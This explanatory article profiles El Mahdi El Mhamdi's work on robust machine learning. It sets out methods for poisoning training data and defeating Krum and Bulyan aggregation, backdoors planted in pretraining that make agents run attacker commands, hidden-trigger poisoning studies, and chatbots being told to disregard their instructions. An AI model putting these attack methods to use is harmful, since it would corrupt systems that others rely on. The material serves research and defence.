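# El Mahdi El Mhamdi's French-language talks on AI safety, robustness and big tech

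## Who is El Mahdi El Mhamdi, and where has he spoken in French about AI?

El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a Moroccan computer scientist at École polytechnique, the French engineering school. He studies how machine-learning systems behave when some of their data are false or some of their machines are hostile. In November 2019, he and the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang published *Le Fabuleux Chantier* ("the fabulous endeavour"), a French book for general readers. It is about "robustly beneficial" AI, their term for AI that does good even when data are flawed, people err or attackers interfere. The two public appearances that tie El Mhamdi most closely to French-speaking audiences both concern this book: its launch in Lausanne on 28 November 2019 and a Swiss broadcast on 27 April 2020.

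He trained at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* reports that he had just completed his doctorate in Rachid Guerraoui's Distributed Computing Laboratory. Distributed computing studies tasks that many machines carry out together, and a long-standing problem in the field is what to do when some of those machines crash or send false messages. His doctoral thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning* (El Mhamdi, 2020), studies this problem in machine learning at two scales. The longer part deals with the failure of a whole participant, such as one computer among many. The shorter part deals with the failure of a single neuron or synapse inside a neural network, and proves upper limits on the error that such a failure can pass forward through the network. El Mhamdi intended the framework to apply beyond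 computers, and his examples include brains, the metabolic networks of living organisms, and the data centres that recommend content to a billion social media users.

He received some press attention before the book. In December 2017 he, Guerraoui and two colleagues presented a paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on how people can interrupt a group of learning machines without teaching them to avoid interruption. In an article titled *Two Moroccan researchers show how Man can keep the upper hand*, the Moroccan news site Yabiladi quoted him comparing the method to the memory-erasing device in the film *Men in Black*.

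He had moved to France by 2020, when *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020) listed his affiliation as École polytechnique. An undated Polytechnique Insights profile, *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, describes him as an assistant professor there and a research scientist at Google, with which he later broke.

His more recent research stays close to his thesis. Much of it concerns data poisoning, which means placing false or harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. IP Paris, the group of schools that includes École polytechnique, lists three 2025 papers on the subject that he wrote with Wassim Bouaziz and Nicolas Usunier. One turns attacks on the training process into attacks through data alone. The other two use poisoning harmlessly, as a hidden mark that lets a dataset's owner check whether someone has trained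 a model on it. Papers from 2024, whose co-authors include the statistician Michael I. Jordan, deal with the incentives of people who learn together.

Hoang came to the subject from mathematics and popular science. He graduated from École polytechnique, took his doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal and then worked at MIT and EPFL, according to Polytechnique Insights. According to his own career summary, reposted by DeepEnrich, he was at MIT in 2015 and worked at EPFL as a researcher and science communicator from August 2016 to July 2022. He created Science4All, a mostly French-language YouTube channel with more than 220,000 subscribers, and ran ZettaBytes, a channel about EPFL's computer science research. He had already written a book on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. He is also co-founder and president of Tournesol, a project that recommends videos based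 on its contributors' judgements. He and El Mhamdi also published research papers with Guerraoui in 2022 and 2023.

### How a model learns, and how false data get in

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the model makes small errors on the available examples. The gradient is the list of changes, one for each parameter, that would reduce the error.

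A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses which videos, posts or products a user sees. A very small one is enough to show the procedure. Suppose it keeps one parameter for each video, an estimate of how many minutes a viewer will watch, and puts the video with the highest estimate at the top of the page. The estimate for one hour-long video starts at 2 minutes. Four viewers then watch it for 5, 6, 6 and 7 minutes.

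If the error for each viewer is half the square of the gap between the guess and the minutes watched, then the gradient for that viewer is the guess minus the minutes watched. The four gradients are −3, −4, −4 and −5, and their average is −4. A negative gradient means that the guess is too low. Training subtracts a fraction of the average gradient from the parameter, so with a fraction of one half, the guess rises from 2 to 4. In the next round, the average gradient is −2 and the guess rises to 5. Further rounds bring the guess closer to 6, the viewers' true average.

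Real models differ mainly in scale. In the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning*, from about 2019, El Mhamdi put the number of parameters at up to ten billion, with each gradient containing as many numbers. No single computer handles this comfortably, and El Mhamdi cited a 2012 newspaper headline about the 16,000 computers that researchers needed to identify a cat. The work is also spread across computers because the data are already spread out. El Mhamdi counted 3.9 billion internet users, and he observed in the thesis that meaningful data are rarely found in one location, which gives learners a strong reason to cooperate.

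The usual arrangement has one central machine, the server, and many others, the workers. The server sends every worker the current parameters. Each worker draws a sample from its own data, computes a gradient on that sample and sends the gradient back. The server then combines what it has received into one update. The method by which it does so is the aggregation rule, and the standard rule is the plain average that the example used:

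new parameters = old parameters − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from the n workers, and the step size is the fraction of one half above. Because each worker sees only a sample, the method requires an honest worker's gradient to be right on average rather than exactly. This means that its average over many samples equals the gradient of the model's overall error, so sampling errors tend to cancel out.

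Deliberate errors do not cancel out. As a small example of data poisoning, suppose the fourth viewer is a fake account whose owner leaves the video running for 47 minutes instead of 7. The gradients become −3, −4, −4 and −45, with an average of −14, and the guess jumps from 2 to 9 in one round. If training continues on the same data, the guess settles near 16. If a rival video holds its viewers for 8 minutes on average, the system would rank it first with honest data, since 8 is more than 6, but one fake viewer among four reverses the order after a single round.

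An attacker who takes over a worker has more freedom, because a machine can send any number, including one that no real viewer could have produced. In the example, a hostile fourth worker only has to send +11. The average of −3, −4, −4 and +11 is zero, so the guess stays at 2 and the system learns nothing while the attack lasts. El Mhamdi proved in the thesis that the standard method is brittle for this reason, and proposed replacements for the average. The best known is a rule called Krum.

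In his slides, he treats the fake account and the hijacked machine as the same problem. Anything that generates gradients can count as a "worker", including a social media account, so bad data are equivalent to a bad worker. This abstraction gives the attacker more power than most fake accounts have in practice, since an account can only watch, click and post, whereas a machine can send +11. It is still a cautious assumption, because a defence that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one. He also distinguishes poisoning from two kinds of attack that do not interfere with training: evasion, which means feeding misleading input to a trained model, and exploration, which means querying a model to extract private information.

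Recommender systems matter so much in El Mhamdi's public work because their training data come from the public. In principle, anyone can influence what YouTube's algorithm learns about a video by opening accounts and watching it, without breaking into YouTube. The systems also have a very large reach, as some 70% of the videos watched on YouTube follow a recommendation by the algorithm rather than a direct search, according to EPFL's article on the book. A year earlier, El Mhamdi had made recommender systems his main example in the ZettaBytes, EPFL video *AI Safety against Adversarial Attacks (ft. El Mahdi El Mhamdi)* (2018), whose reading list consists largely of work on anti-vaccination material on YouTube and Facebook.

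The same threats recur in his later appearances. The notice for his March 2019 podcast interview, on Changelog's *El Mahdi El Mhamdi* page, mentions poisoned data sets and hacked machines. In *On the security of large AI models*, the abstract of a talk at the Montréal research institute Mila, El Mhamdi (2024) listed corrupt data, compromised machines, and disinformation through fake accounts and "astroturfing" (staging what looks like spontaneous popular support). By then he had added a much stronger claim, that nobody can secure AI models without limiting their number of parameters.

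### The public appearances

The source for the Swiss broadcast is Avis d'experts, a website that collects media contributions by Swiss academics. Its entry *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020) gives the date and briefly describes the book and its authors' concern about "superintelligence". The guests' names appear in the related items under another entry, *The TPG year* (2023), which identify El Mhamdi and Hoang as EPFL researchers. The table lists this broadcast with the other publicly documented appearances.

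| Date | Appearance | Format | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | *AI Safety against Adversarial Attacks*, ZettaBytes channel, EPFL | Online video | English title and description |
| 4 March 2019 | *Practical AI*, episode 33 | Podcast interview | English |
| About 2019 | *Robust Distributed Learning*, EPFL | Lecture | English slides |
| 28 November 2019 | Launch of *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, EPFL, with Hoang | Public event, filmed | Unstated; French is plausible |
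| 27 April 2020 | Swiss broadcast, with Hoang | Broadcast interview | Unstated; probably French |
| From 2020 | *Robustly Beneficial*, with Hoang and Louis Faucon | Podcast series | Unstated; probably English |
| 19 June 2024 | *On the security of large AI models*, Mila, Montréal | Research talk, given online | English title and abstract |

The broadcast is more likely than the launch to have been in French. Avis d'experts is a joint project of universities and two public broadcasters, RTS, which serves French-speaking Switzerland, and RSI, which serves Italian-speaking Switzerland. Two authors promoting a book that existed only in French would almost certainly have been guests of RTS, although the entry names neither the station nor the programme. The English title doesn't count against this, since the site presents its entries in four languages. The launch was for a French book in a French-speaking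 city, Lausanne, but EPFL does much of its scientific work in English and announced the event in an English article.

The podcast *Robustly Beneficial* probably does not belong to the French record. In the summary reposted by DeepEnrich, Hoang calls two of his other podcasts "French-speaking", but not this one. The Mila talk does not belong there either, although Mila is in a largely French-speaking city. It is still the best-documented item from 2023 to 2026, when public interest in AI risk grew most. El Mhamdi may well have given lectures or interviews in French during those years, but none has a confirmed date and venue. On 27 April 2023, the guest on a Swiss programme about whether people should fear artificial intelligence was his former supervisor, Guerraoui, rather than El Mhamdi.

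The ZettaBytes video and the *Practical AI* episode are online, and EPFL links to a video of the launch, so readers can check claims about them against the recordings. The published entry for the Swiss broadcast is a two-sentence summary with no transcript. It establishes that the broadcast took place and what it was about, but not whether a particular argument came from El Mhamdi or Hoang. The Mila abstract describes, in El Mhamdi's own terms, what he planned to argue, but doesn't record what he said on the day.

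His most easily quoted remarks come from English-language press articles, not talks. EPFL's news article is the source for his remarks on smartphones and recommender systems, which accompany the book. The *Men in Black* comparison comes from Yabiladi, and may be a translation, since Yabiladi also publishes in French. The book is the fullest statement of his views in French, but it is a written work with two authors.

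## How can machine learning withstand participants that send false information?

Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, who imagined Byzantine generals camped with their troops around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, but some are traitors, who may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. The loyal generals need a procedure that works even though they don't know who the traitors are.

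Training a model across many machines raises a similar problem. A server receives gradients from n participants, up to f of which may be Byzantine, and must turn them into one update without being able to identify the unreliable ones. Training that still makes progress under these conditions is called Byzantine-resilient, and Krum was an early method for it.

### Why weighted averages fail

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, began by proving that a single Byzantine participant can steer any aggregation rule that takes a weighted average. Suppose the server multiplies each gradient V by a fixed, non-zero weight λ and adds up the results:

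F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

If participant n wants the outcome to be U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Putting this into the first formula gives F = U, which completes the proof. The hostile worker that sent +11 in the earlier video example used this method. Its weight was one quarter, its target was zero, and the honest gradients were −3, −4 and −4.

An attacker has to know the other participants' gradients to make the average exactly what it wants. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does, and that Byzantine participants can collude. An attacker that knows less could still ruin the average by sending a huge number. Reducing a suspect's weight does not help, because the attacker can send a proportionally larger number. The server can set the weight to zero only if it already knows who the attacker is.

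### How Krum chooses a gradient

The alternative is to select one gradient instead of blending them all. Two colluding attackers can defeat the obvious rule, which is to select the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Suppose the model has one parameter and four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. One attacker sends −50, which pulls the average far from the honest values. The other sends −9.14, which is the average of all six numbers. The server selects −9.14 because the average of a set has the smallest total squared distance to its members.

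A safer method is to examine every group of n − f gradients and keep the most tightly clustered one, but the number of groups grows exponentially. With 39 participants, of whom 18 may be Byzantine, there are more than 60 billion. Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, gets a similar effect much more cheaply:

1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of gradients.
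2. It scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update and discards the rest.

The method requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so one attacker calls for at least five participants. Take the same four honest values and a single attacker that sends −20. The plain average is −3.14, which has the wrong sign and would move the parameter in the wrong direction. Under Krum, each value has 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours:

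| Value sent | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and either 0.9 or 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −20 (attacker) | 0.9 and 1.0 | 436.81 + 441 = 877.81 |

Krum picks 1.0, close to the honest average of 1.075. It can still pick an attacker's gradient, but only if that gradient's score is at least as low as every honest score, and the distances between honest gradients keep those scores low. Each honest gradient's score leaves out the f + 1 gradients farthest from it. At most f of these can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest and lies at least as far away as any neighbour included in the score. An attacker's gradient must therefore be near the honest group to be picked. For example, Krum would pick 1.05 here if an attacker sent it, but that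 value would do no harm.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, but only if honest participants' sampling noise is small enough. With five participants and one attacker, their formula requires the noise in a typical parameter to be less than about a quarter of the gradient's size there. Larger samples make this easier to satisfy because the noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Near the end of training, the true gradient approaches zero and the guarantee no longer holds. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the version they presented at NIPS, they argued that Krum was the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for this kind of training.

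### Bulyan, and the attacks on both rules

A year later, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that this guarantee is too weak for models with many parameters. Krum selects a gradient by its overall distance from the others, and in a large model the small differences between honest gradients add up to a large distance. An attacker can therefore send a gradient that is off by that whole distance in a single parameter.

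Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest gradients vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 20,000. An attacker sends the honest average for every parameter except one, where it sends −20 instead of 1. Its squared distance from an honest gradient is about 10,000 for the ordinary parameters plus 441 for the false one. Krum therefore selects the attacker's gradient over every honest one, although it rejected −20 in the one-parameter example. The attacker could have shifted that parameter by nearly 100 and still been selected, and this limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Training may then settle down, as proved, but on a useless model.

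Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each parameter:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f gradients.
2. For each parameter separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to that median.

In the illustration, −20 would be far from the median for its parameter, so the second step would drop it. Bulyan requires a stricter condition than Krum, n ≥ 4f + 3, which ensures that honest gradients outnumber Byzantine ones among those selected. Tolerating one attacker therefore requires at least seven participants instead of five. With 39 participants, Krum's condition allows up to 18 attackers, while Bulyan's allows up to 9.

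Bulyan's advantage did not last long. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) attacked both rules with small changes to all the parameters, rather than one large change. Their attacker estimates the average and standard deviation of each parameter from the data of the machines it controls, so it doesn't need to see the honest gradients. It then shifts every parameter by about one standard deviation. Some honest participants send values even further from the average, so the false values look like normal variation. If 24 of 50 machines are corrupt, the attacker controls the median as long as at least two honest machines send values further out than its own, which it can expect with a shift of up to 1.75 standard deviations.

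The same method can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern, here a bright square in one corner. Baruch and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Aggregation rule | Fall in accuracy, 20% of machines corrupt | Images with the pattern that got the attacker's answer, 24% corrupt |
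|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean (averages the values nearest the median) | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The drops in accuracy are relative to a small model that reached 59.6% without an attack. Krum did worst because it uses a single participant's gradient, which was often the attacker's. Even with 5% of the machines corrupt, its accuracy fell by a third. The plain average did best because honest gradients diluted the false ones. A defence against extreme values can therefore make a system more vulnerable to moderate ones. Averaging is still unsafe, however, because an attacker can have one machine send an enormous number and use the rest for the subtler attack.

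### When honest participants differ

The original proof for Krum assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source, but phones, hospitals and social media users do not. Researchers use the term "heterogeneity" for how much honest participants' data differ. Heterogeneity makes an unusual honest participant hard to distinguish from an attacker. In the worked example, the participant that sent 1.3 had the worst score among the honest ones. If its data always differ in this way, Krum may never learn from them.

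One response is to bring the gradients closer together before choosing among them. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, including itself. In the example, every honest value becomes 1.075 and the attacker's becomes −4.25, so Krum returns the exact average of the honest values.

Another is MultiKrum, which averages the m gradients with the lowest scores instead of keeping only one. With m = 4, it too returns 1.075. The 2017 paper proposed it without a full analysis, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a resilience property for a slightly modified version. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, present what they call the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. They measure robustness by the worst-case value of the squared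 distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients. Lower values are better.

For 50 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, their formulas guarantee a ratio of at most 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for MultiKrum with m = 40. MultiKrum's true worst-case ratio is at least 1.3, and no rule can guarantee a ratio below 0.33. Because the ratio multiplies the variance, the permitted error grows as honest users differ more from each other, even if the number of attackers stays the same.

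Recent experiments suggest that this loss of accuracy is large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) compares robust training of one common model with training of a shared representation, the part of a model that turns raw data into useful features. The shared representation raised accuracy under attack by 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 18.9 to 22.1 points on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The advantage held for two aggregation rules and two attacks. On FEMNIST, accuracy stayed near 90% with only ten honest participants and five Byzantine ones that imitated an honest participant. *FedIDM* (2026) tests a newer method in which participants condense their data into small representative sets. With 250 participants whose data differed, this method had lower error than Bulyan and MultiKrum.

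The developers ran these tests themselves and chose the attacks, and the history of Krum and Bulyan is a reason to be cautious about the results. New attacks also keep appearing. *XFED* (2026), for example, describes an attack on Byzantine-robust classifiers that does not require the attackers to collude.

Robust rules may also be the wrong choice against weaker attackers. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Peng, Li, Vlaski and Ling reported that the plain average is more robust than robust rules if honest users' data differ and attackers can only falsify labels. El Mhamdi's cautious choice to treat fake accounts like hijacked machines can therefore reduce accuracy.

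### Participants who lie to gain influence

Byzantine resilience usually assumes an honest majority, but on a social media platform every user may want to pull the algorithm towards their own preferences. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues asked whether participants gain by lying in that situation. The question is directly relevant to co-author Hoang's project Tournesol, which relies on contributors' judgements.

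The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance (not squared distance) to everyone's votes. Each voter in effect pulls the result towards their own vote with the same force, however far away they are, so no minority can move it arbitrarily far. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the result closer to their true preference by reporting a false one. On a single scale, such as how many minutes a video should last, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is strategyproof when the number of voters is odd. With two or more dimensions, the geometric median is not strategyproof. In a simple case with three voters, voting honestly can leave a voter up to 1.15 times as far from their preferred outcome as lying would. In specially constructed cases, this factor has no upper limit.

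El-Mhamdi and colleagues also proved that in large electorates, one voter can gain only a limited amount by lying if votes come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The limit depends on how polarised the votes are. When opinions vary about equally in every direction, lying gains almost nothing. When voters disagree far more about one issue than about the rest, a voter can gain a lot by lying, and the best lie is to vote more along the polarised issue than their real views justify. If many people do this, the votes become more polarised, which increases the incentive to lie.

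As a remedy, they propose a "skewed" geometric median, which weakens each voter's influence on polarised issues and strengthens it on others. They left open how to calculate the right adjustment in general. Taking the median of each issue separately is strategyproof, but it can produce absurd results. If three voters each want to give the whole budget to a different project, that method gives every project nothing, while the geometric median gives each a third.

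### Use in practice

Software for these methods has existed since 2019, when Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues released AGGREGATHOR, a framework for Byzantine-resilient training. Evidence of use outside research is harder to find, and public evidence that companies use Krum or MultiKrum in their products is lacking. Bareilles and colleagues write that practitioners prefer MultiKrum to Krum, but they cite research papers, many of which compare the rules in experiments.

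In the March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its guide to attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules among the defences for federated learning. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates. NIST (2025) also warns that "motivated adversaries can bypass these defenses" by designing updates that pass the rule's tests, as Baruch and colleagues had done. Limiting the size of each gradient and using differential privacy both help to some extent, but usually reduce accuracy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result barely changes when one person's data are added or removed.

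NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents all involve systems that kept learning after their release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. In each case, the attackers supplied false data through ordinary use of the service, without needing to send gradients.

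## Why does he say large AI models cannot be made secure, and why did he leave Google?

El Mhamdi argues that the most accurate AI models must learn from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, and that no training method can do this while fully protecting privacy and keeping attackers out. The argument comes from *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023). According to The New York Times, Google refused to let him publish the paper in January 2022, and he resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship".

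### Why large models are hard to secure

Developers can't find enough verified text to train the largest models, so they use what the public writes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and the world's books about 10 trillion. A billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 1,000 trillion in a decade. Half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media conversations, 27% from web pages, and 4% from Wikipedia. Some of the people who write this text are malicious, and many don't know that a company will train a model on it.

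Models tend to be most accurate when they fit their training data completely, which means memorising much of it, including private details. This takes a great many parameters. The paper borrows an argument from Alan Turing to estimate how many, starting from the 10¹⁵ synapses in the human brain. If only 1% of them were essential to conversation, a model would still need 10 trillion parameters.

Users also disagree about what a model should learn. Some would complete the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer, and others with Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. Collecting more text from each of them would not resolve the disagreement.

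Even users who agreed on everything would send the server different gradients, because each has only a sample of the data. Suppose the gradients for single data points have a standard deviation of σ in each of a model's d parameters. A user's average over m data points will then typically be a distance of σ√(d/m) from the true gradient. With σ = 1, d = 10 billion and m = 10,000, that distance is 1,000, although the typical error in any one parameter is only 0.01. The user would need 10 billion data points to reduce the distance to 1. El Mhamdi's 2018 attack on Krum exploited distances of this kind.

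According to the paper, training can withstand poisoning when most users are honest and each has plenty of data from the same source, but language data never meet these conditions.

### The privacy and poisoning bounds

To prove results about such systems, El-Mhamdi and colleagues study a simpler task called mean estimation, which is estimating the average of a distribution from samples, some of which may be false or private. Training averages gradients at every step, and in one textbook case the finished model is the average of the users' vectors (lists of numbers). A method that could secure every kind of training would therefore have to secure mean estimation too.

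For privacy, the paper uses differential privacy. An estimator M satisfies it if, for every user n and every set X of possible results,

P[M(all users) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε × P[M(all users except n) ∈ X] + δ

Here P means probability, ε limits how much one person can change the probability of a result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.1 lets the probability change by about 10%, and ε = 2 lets it change by a factor of about seven. The paper gives ε = 14 for Apple's iOS 10, which allows a factor of more than a million.

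Any estimator that meets this condition has some input for which its expected squared error is at least

k × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴)

N is the number of users, d is the number of parameters, and Δ is the maximum length of a user's vector. The factor k depends on ε and δ, and does not fall as the guarantee becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow as √d. The minimum error then grows roughly as d²/N², so they conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. A model with trillions of parameters cannot meet this requirement, since the world has only about 8 billion people.

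A small example illustrates the short proof of the poisoning bound. Suppose five users, one of whom may be an attacker, send numbers to a server, and let Δ be 8. Four users send −8 and one sends +8. If the attacker sent +8, the honest average is −8. If the attacker is instead one of the four, and the user who sent +8 is an honest person with an unusual view, the honest average is −4. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so its safest answer is −6, which is wrong by 2 either way.

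In general, if f of the N users may be attackers, no estimator can guarantee a squared error below

f² × Δ² / (N − f)²

The published theorem states half this amount, but its proof gives the full amount. In the example, the formula gives 1 × 64 / 16 = 4, the square of 2.

### Fixes after training, and the call for a moratorium

Companies mostly try to make models safe after training them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call these attempts "alchemical fixes" because they may work, but no one can show when they will fail. Fixed rules cover only what their writers foresaw. TikTok, for example, removed content with the hashtag #StoptheSteal but failed to ban #StoptheStealing. Old faults can also return. Developers corrected gendered translations of Turkish pronouns in 2018, but the same problem appeared with Hungarian in 2021.

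Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller and more reliable dataset. The authors accept that it reduces harm, but argue that a model which behaves well in most conversations may still behave badly when given an unusual prompt. Testers cannot try every prompt in advance, and 15% of each day's Google searches are new. Pre-prompting puts written instructions, such as a description of a well-behaved assistant, before the user's message. Users have bypassed these instructions simply by telling the chatbot to disregard them, and a long conversation can push the instructions out of the text the model takes into account.

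The paper therefore calls for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models by companies and public bodies. The moratorium would cover any model with many parameters trained mostly on varied, user-generated data, including large recommender systems as well as chatbots. It would not cover research, and the authors want much more research on security. They set no end date. Instead, they ask regulators to presume that large models break laws such as the EU's data protection regulation until their developers prove otherwise, much as makers of aircraft and medicines must.

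### From the theorems to real language models

The theorems are about mean estimation, and the step to language models is an argument rather than a proof. A limit on methods that work for every learning problem does not rule out a method that works for language alone. The paper describes training as "unlikely to be easier" than mean estimation. It also relies on a result that poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients, which researchers have proved for linear and logistic regression, two much simpler kinds of model. A 2023 survey, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, presents the finding more firmly than the paper does, as an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

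Model size also matters less than El Mhamdi suggested in the abstract of his 2024 talk at Mila, which presented the number of parameters as the obstacle to security. That number affects the poisoning bound only through the assumption that Δ grows with √d. In the paper's example, a model has 10¹² parameters and one user in every thousand is malicious, and no one can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶, which is a distance of 1,000. On the same assumption, honest vectors may be up to a million long, so the error is 0.1% of that length, whatever the size of the model. This percentage can still understate the danger, because honest gradients largely cancel out near the end of training, and a small push from an attacker may then outweigh their average.

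The privacy bound contains d, but a logarithmic factor removes most of its effect at realistic sizes. With a trillion parameters (d) and a billion users (N), d²/N² is a million. Dividing by (log 2d)⁴, which is about 640,000 with natural logarithms, leaves less than 2, which is then multiplied by k. Unless k is very large, the result is tiny compared with vectors whose squared length may reach a trillion. However, the bound covers only one round of averaging, and training uses many thousands of rounds, each of which uses up some privacy.

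Both results also describe the worst case, which is usually the right standard in security because attackers look for it. But attackers choose only their own data, and the poisoning proof also requires honest users to differ from one another as sharply as the attackers differ from them. Real users may differ less than that, which would make them easier to protect.

Google has since tested the privacy claim in practice. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2. The team tested it on about a million training samples and found no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. Training this way made the model much less accurate. It answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 40% for an ordinary model of the same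 size, and the team judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

This supports the trade-off, but Google used a narrower meaning of "private" than El Mhamdi does. The guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than each person, so someone whose secret appears in many passages gets much less protection. Protecting passages is also easier because the 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 13 billion of them, so there are more units to protect than model parameters. According to the paper, large models cannot meet that condition.

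### What poisoning experiments show

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support El Mhamdi's warning, but his theorems do not capture why the attacks work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 of these documents, but not from 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In the poisoning bound, an attacker's influence depends on their share of the users, and a share this small would allow almost no error. The attack probably works because honest text never contains the trigger, and so never contradicts what the attacker teaches.

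Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened such backdoors, but they did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using agents, which are models that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned at most 0.1% of the early training text and kept all later training clean. The backdoor survived, and the agents ran an attacker's commands when the trigger appeared. The agents performed as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, so standard tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

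Attacks also succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This agrees with El Mhamdi's claim about size, although Hu and colleagues suggest a different cause, that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. A developer could still limit the damage by requiring a person to approve each command. The theorems do not rule out this kind of security, which is narrower than what the paper requires.

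Another possible answer is to select the data more carefully. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned data. That may not be enough if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can publish 2,500.

El Mhamdi's later research shows that some poisoned training data is hard to recognise. In *Winter Soldier*, which he co-wrote, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either in the training data. They searched for texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the secret's gradient, so that training on those texts moves the model towards the secret. They had to poison less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The method,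 one of his hidden marks for datasets, requires knowledge of the model's design, but a filter that searches for the secret would find nothing.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a further problem with checking data one set at a time. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They found the same pattern elsewhere:

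| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Takes on a 19th-century persona, after training on archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as 7, in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

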